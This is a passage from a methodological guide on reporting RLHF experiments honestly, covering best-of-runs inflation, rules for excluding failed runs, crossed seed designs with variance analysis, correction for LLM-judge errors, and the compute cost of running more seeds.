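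Suppose a developer chooses among four runs by a judge's win rate. If the judge reliably rejects overoptimised text, the developer will pick a bad policy only if all four runs fail, which happens about 0.4 per cent of the time. But the chosen run's win rate will overstate how good the policy is, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

For example, let ten policies have true win rates that average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge makes 200 comparisons for each, which adds a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured win rate will average

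50 + 1.54 × √(2² + 3.5²) ≈ 56 per cent

The chosen policy's true win rate averages only about 51.5 per cent. Most of the apparent gain would disappear on new prompts.

Scoring the chosen policy again on fresh prompts removes this inflation. It doesn't remove the judge's bias toward one policy's style, which would affect the new scores too. To avoid that bias, the developer needs human comparisons or a different judge, preferably one that wasn't used to choose the policy.

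Selection also distorts comparisons between methods. Of two game-playing algorithms, CURL and DER, CURL had the higher published scores, but its evaluation took the maximum over several scores and DER's did not. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's.

Best-run figures appear in RLHF too. Huang and colleagues' win rate of nearly 80 per cent comes from the best of their four 6.9B policies. If the four results were roughly normally distributed, the best would typically lie about one standard deviation above the average. The figure fairly describes that released checkpoint, but someone who repeats the recipe once should expect a slightly lower win rate.

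### Whether to exclude a failed run

Excluding runs 3 and 4 from the first table would raise the mean win rate from 32 to 49 per cent and cut the standard deviation from 20 points to 1.4. An exclusion that changes the results this much needs a better reason than the runs' low win rates.

A proven fault is a good reason to exclude a run. If a disk error corrupted a checkpoint or someone launched a run with the wrong learning rate, a user who followed the recipe correctly would not get the same result. The developer should be able to show the fault without referring to the result, and should check the successful runs for it too. If dropout was accidentally switched on in all four runs and only two failed, excluding those two would leave two faulty runs in the average, so the developer should repeat all four.

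Checking every run for bugs also guards against bias, because people look harder for bugs in runs that disappoint them. If they check only the failed runs, every run they exclude is a bad result, so the average rises even when each exclusion is justified.

A team also has good reason to exclude a run that breaks a rule fixed before training. The rule might discard any run whose KL goes above 40 nats, which would remove runs 3 and 4. Anyone who uses the recipe can apply the same rule, so it becomes part of the recipe, and the team has to report the extra training runs it requires. With a rejection rate r, getting one accepted policy takes 1/(1 − r) runs on average, or two runs when half are rejected. A policy can become bad at a low KL or stay good at a high one, so the rejected runs still need a judge's score.

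Leaving failed runs out of the results would overstate how well the recipe works, because overoptimisation usually happens without any fault in the run. The 1B failures came from the reward model, the penalty and the sampled responses, all of which the recipe specifies or generates, so another user would face the same risk.

Calling a run an "outlier" doesn't answer this argument, because the word describes how far a result is from the others without explaining why. If four runs split two and two, it isn't even clear which pair would be the outliers.

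By default, a report should include every run that followed the recipe, even if the cause of a failure is unknown. Huang and colleagues did this, and even their plots of win rate against summary length include the overoptimised policies, with a note saying so. The table lists the main result and the extra information to report for each decision.

| Decision | Main result | Also report |
|---|---|---|
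| Keep the run | Failure rate with its interval, and every run's score | Mean of the good runs, labelled as such |
| Exclude it for a proven fault | Results of the remaining runs and any replacement | Evidence of the fault, and the results with the run included |
| Reject it under a rule fixed beforehand | Results of the accepted runs | The rule, the rejection rate and the total number of runs |

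Each run should have its own row in the results table, showing its learned reward, KL, response length, win rate and the seed used at each training stage. Readers can then tell an overoptimised run from one that never learned. If the team saved checkpoints, a curve of KL against quality is better still.

The report should also include a few randomly chosen samples from every run, on the same prompts. A single run-together summary shows what went wrong in the 1B runs better than the win rate does. Where no single sample shows the fault, a breakdown by type of question can help. In one comparison of seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the share of true statements that a model recognised as true fell from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, while its results on the other two classes hardly changed. The model had started to answer "unknown", so the drop reflected a change in how it answered more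 than a general loss of reasoning.

### Separating the reward model's seed from PPO's

When each reward model gets only one PPO run, as in Huang and colleagues' table, readers can see that some runs failed but not which stage was responsible. A crossed design instead keeps the SFT model fixed and pairs every reward-model seed with every PPO seed.

The table below gives invented win rates, in per cent, for four reward models and four PPO seeds. The bold diagonal contains the four runs from the start of this section.

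| | PPO seed 1 | PPO seed 2 | PPO seed 3 | PPO seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | **50** | 47 | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Reward model B | 49 | **48** | 46 | 49 | 48 |
| Reward model C | 20 | 15 | **18** | 19 | 18 |
| Reward model D | 14 | 49 | 13 | **12** | 22 |

A team with only the diagonal of the table couldn't tell whether the reward models or the PPO seeds caused some runs to fail. The full table shows that reward models A and B work with all of these PPO seeds, C fails with all of them, and D fails with most but can produce a good policy.

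Analysis of variance puts numbers on this. It treats each win rate as

y = μ + R + P + E

where μ is the overall mean, R is the effect of the reward model's seed, P is the effect of the PPO seed, and E is everything left over. The mean square for reward models measures the spread of the row means, multiplied by the number of runs in each row. Here it is 1,094, and the mean square for E is 93. The estimated variance due to the reward model is therefore

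(1,094 − 93)/4 ≈ 250

The same calculation for PPO seeds gives a slightly negative number, which analysts treat as zero. So the reward model's seed accounts for 250/(250 + 93), or about 73 per cent, of the variance, and E accounts for the remaining 27 per cent.

Chance in PPO can still have an effect, because P measures only whether a PPO seed is lucky or unlucky with every reward model. Two runs with the same PPO seed can begin with the same sampled responses, but different rewards soon change the policies and the responses diverge. Most of the effect of chance in PPO is therefore specific to one pairing, such as reward model D with PPO seed 2, and is counted in E along with the error in measuring win rates. With 1,000 comparisons per policy, the measurement error contributes a variance of only about 2.5. To separate the rest of E, a team would have to repeat some pairings with the seeds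 fixed, which would show how much variation comes from arithmetic differences.

The best layout for a fixed number of runs depends on the question. With the variances above, 16 runs give these standard errors for the recipe's mean win rate.

| Layout | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|
| 4 reward models, 4 PPO runs each | 8.3 |
| 8 reward models, 2 PPO runs each | 6.1 |
| 16 reward models, 1 PPO run each | 4.6 |

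Training a new reward model for every run gives the most precise mean, but it can't separate the variance due to the reward model from the variance due to PPO. Eight reward models with two PPO runs each are a reasonable compromise. Four reward models are too few to estimate the variance between them well, just as three runs were too few in the noise-floor experiment.

Training policies against each of Huang and colleagues' four 1B reward models with four PPO seeds would take 16 PPO runs, four of which already exist. Each reward model was trained from its own SFT model, so comparisons between reward models would mix the effects of SFT and reward model training unless every policy started from the same SFT model. With a shared SFT model, at most one of the existing runs would be usable.

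### Correcting for the judge's errors

All these calculations take the win rates as given, although the judge makes mistakes. A team can correct for them with a set of comparisons that people have also judged. Suppose the judge picks the policy's summary in 90 per cent of the cases where people prefer it, and in 20 per cent of the cases where they prefer the reference. If w is the true win rate, the measured win rate is

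m = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), so w = (m − 0.2)/0.7

Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the measured win rates of the two good runs in the first table from 50 and 48 per cent to 43 and 40 per cent. For the failed runs, the same correction turns 18 and 12 per cent into −3 and −11 per cent, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain the −3 but hardly the −11, if the judge made 1,000 comparisons. It is more likely that the judge's error rates differ between policies. The judge may wrongly choose one readable summary over another 20 per cent of the time, but it would seldom choose text without spaces. Error rates measured on good runs therefore shouldn't be applied to failed ones, and each policy needs its own human labels.

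Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't assume fixed error rates. It takes the judge's win rate on a large set of comparisons and adds the human win rate minus the judge's on a small, randomly chosen set. Suppose the judge's win rate is 60 per cent on 2,000 comparisons, and on 200 others the human win rate is 50 per cent and the judge's is 58 per cent. The corrected win rate is 60 + (50 − 58) = 52 per cent.

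This adds more precision when the judge agrees with people more often. The 200 human verdicts alone give a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.3 points if the judge and people disagree on 20 per cent of the comparisons, and 2.2 points if they disagree on 8 per cent.

Correction makes each policy's win rate more accurate but doesn't reduce the variation between policies.

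### Balancing cost against the number of seeds

Repeated training takes a lot of compute. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days. Researchers have long used few runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten were usual in deep reinforcement learning. On their smaller benchmark, they needed 50 to 100 runs to get reliable medians, far more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough.

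In RLHF, evaluation adds to the compute each seed needs. Wolf and colleagues needed about 18 GPU-hours to score each seed with the gold reward model, on top of the 35 for training. At 53 GPU-hours per seed, 11 seeds take about 580 GPU-hours and 59 seeds take over 3,100, even with policies as small as theirs. OpenAI's 6.7B summariser required 320 GPU-days in 2020, so 11 seeds would have taken almost ten GPU-years.

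Some of the time spent on that evaluation could go to running extra seeds. Wolf and colleagues scored each seed about 80 times because they wanted full curves. A team that wants only a failure rate can score just the final checkpoint, which takes about a quarter of an hour at the same speed. It can also use few comparisons per policy, because 50 are enough to identify a severe failure.

More comparisons per policy only slightly improve the precision of a recipe's mean. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, the total standard deviation of a single run's result is 5.2 points with 1,000 comparisons per policy and 5.1 with 4,000. Doubling the number of seeds cuts the standard error of the mean by 29 per cent.

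A reasonable plan for a new recipe is to train many seeds at a small size, where runs take less compute, and a few at the target size. The small runs can show which kinds of failure to look for and provide a rough failure rate. They can't replace the large runs, because the failure rate may rise or fall with size. Researchers who don't have enough compute for even three full runs can repeat only the PPO stage, as long as they report that the reward model was fixed.

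A single run is enough to show that an outcome is possible. *Why2Speak* trained one model with a heavier penalty for staying silent when it should speak, and the share of missed opportunities fell to 0.158. The paper presents this as proof that such a model can exist and makes no claim about how often the training would succeed. It also does not rank its base model and two trained versions, which scored 0.536, 0.520 and 0.549, because the differences fall within the variation between runs. One overoptimised run likewise proves that a recipe can fail, and it is worth publishing even if the team can't repeat the run enough times to estimate how often that happens.
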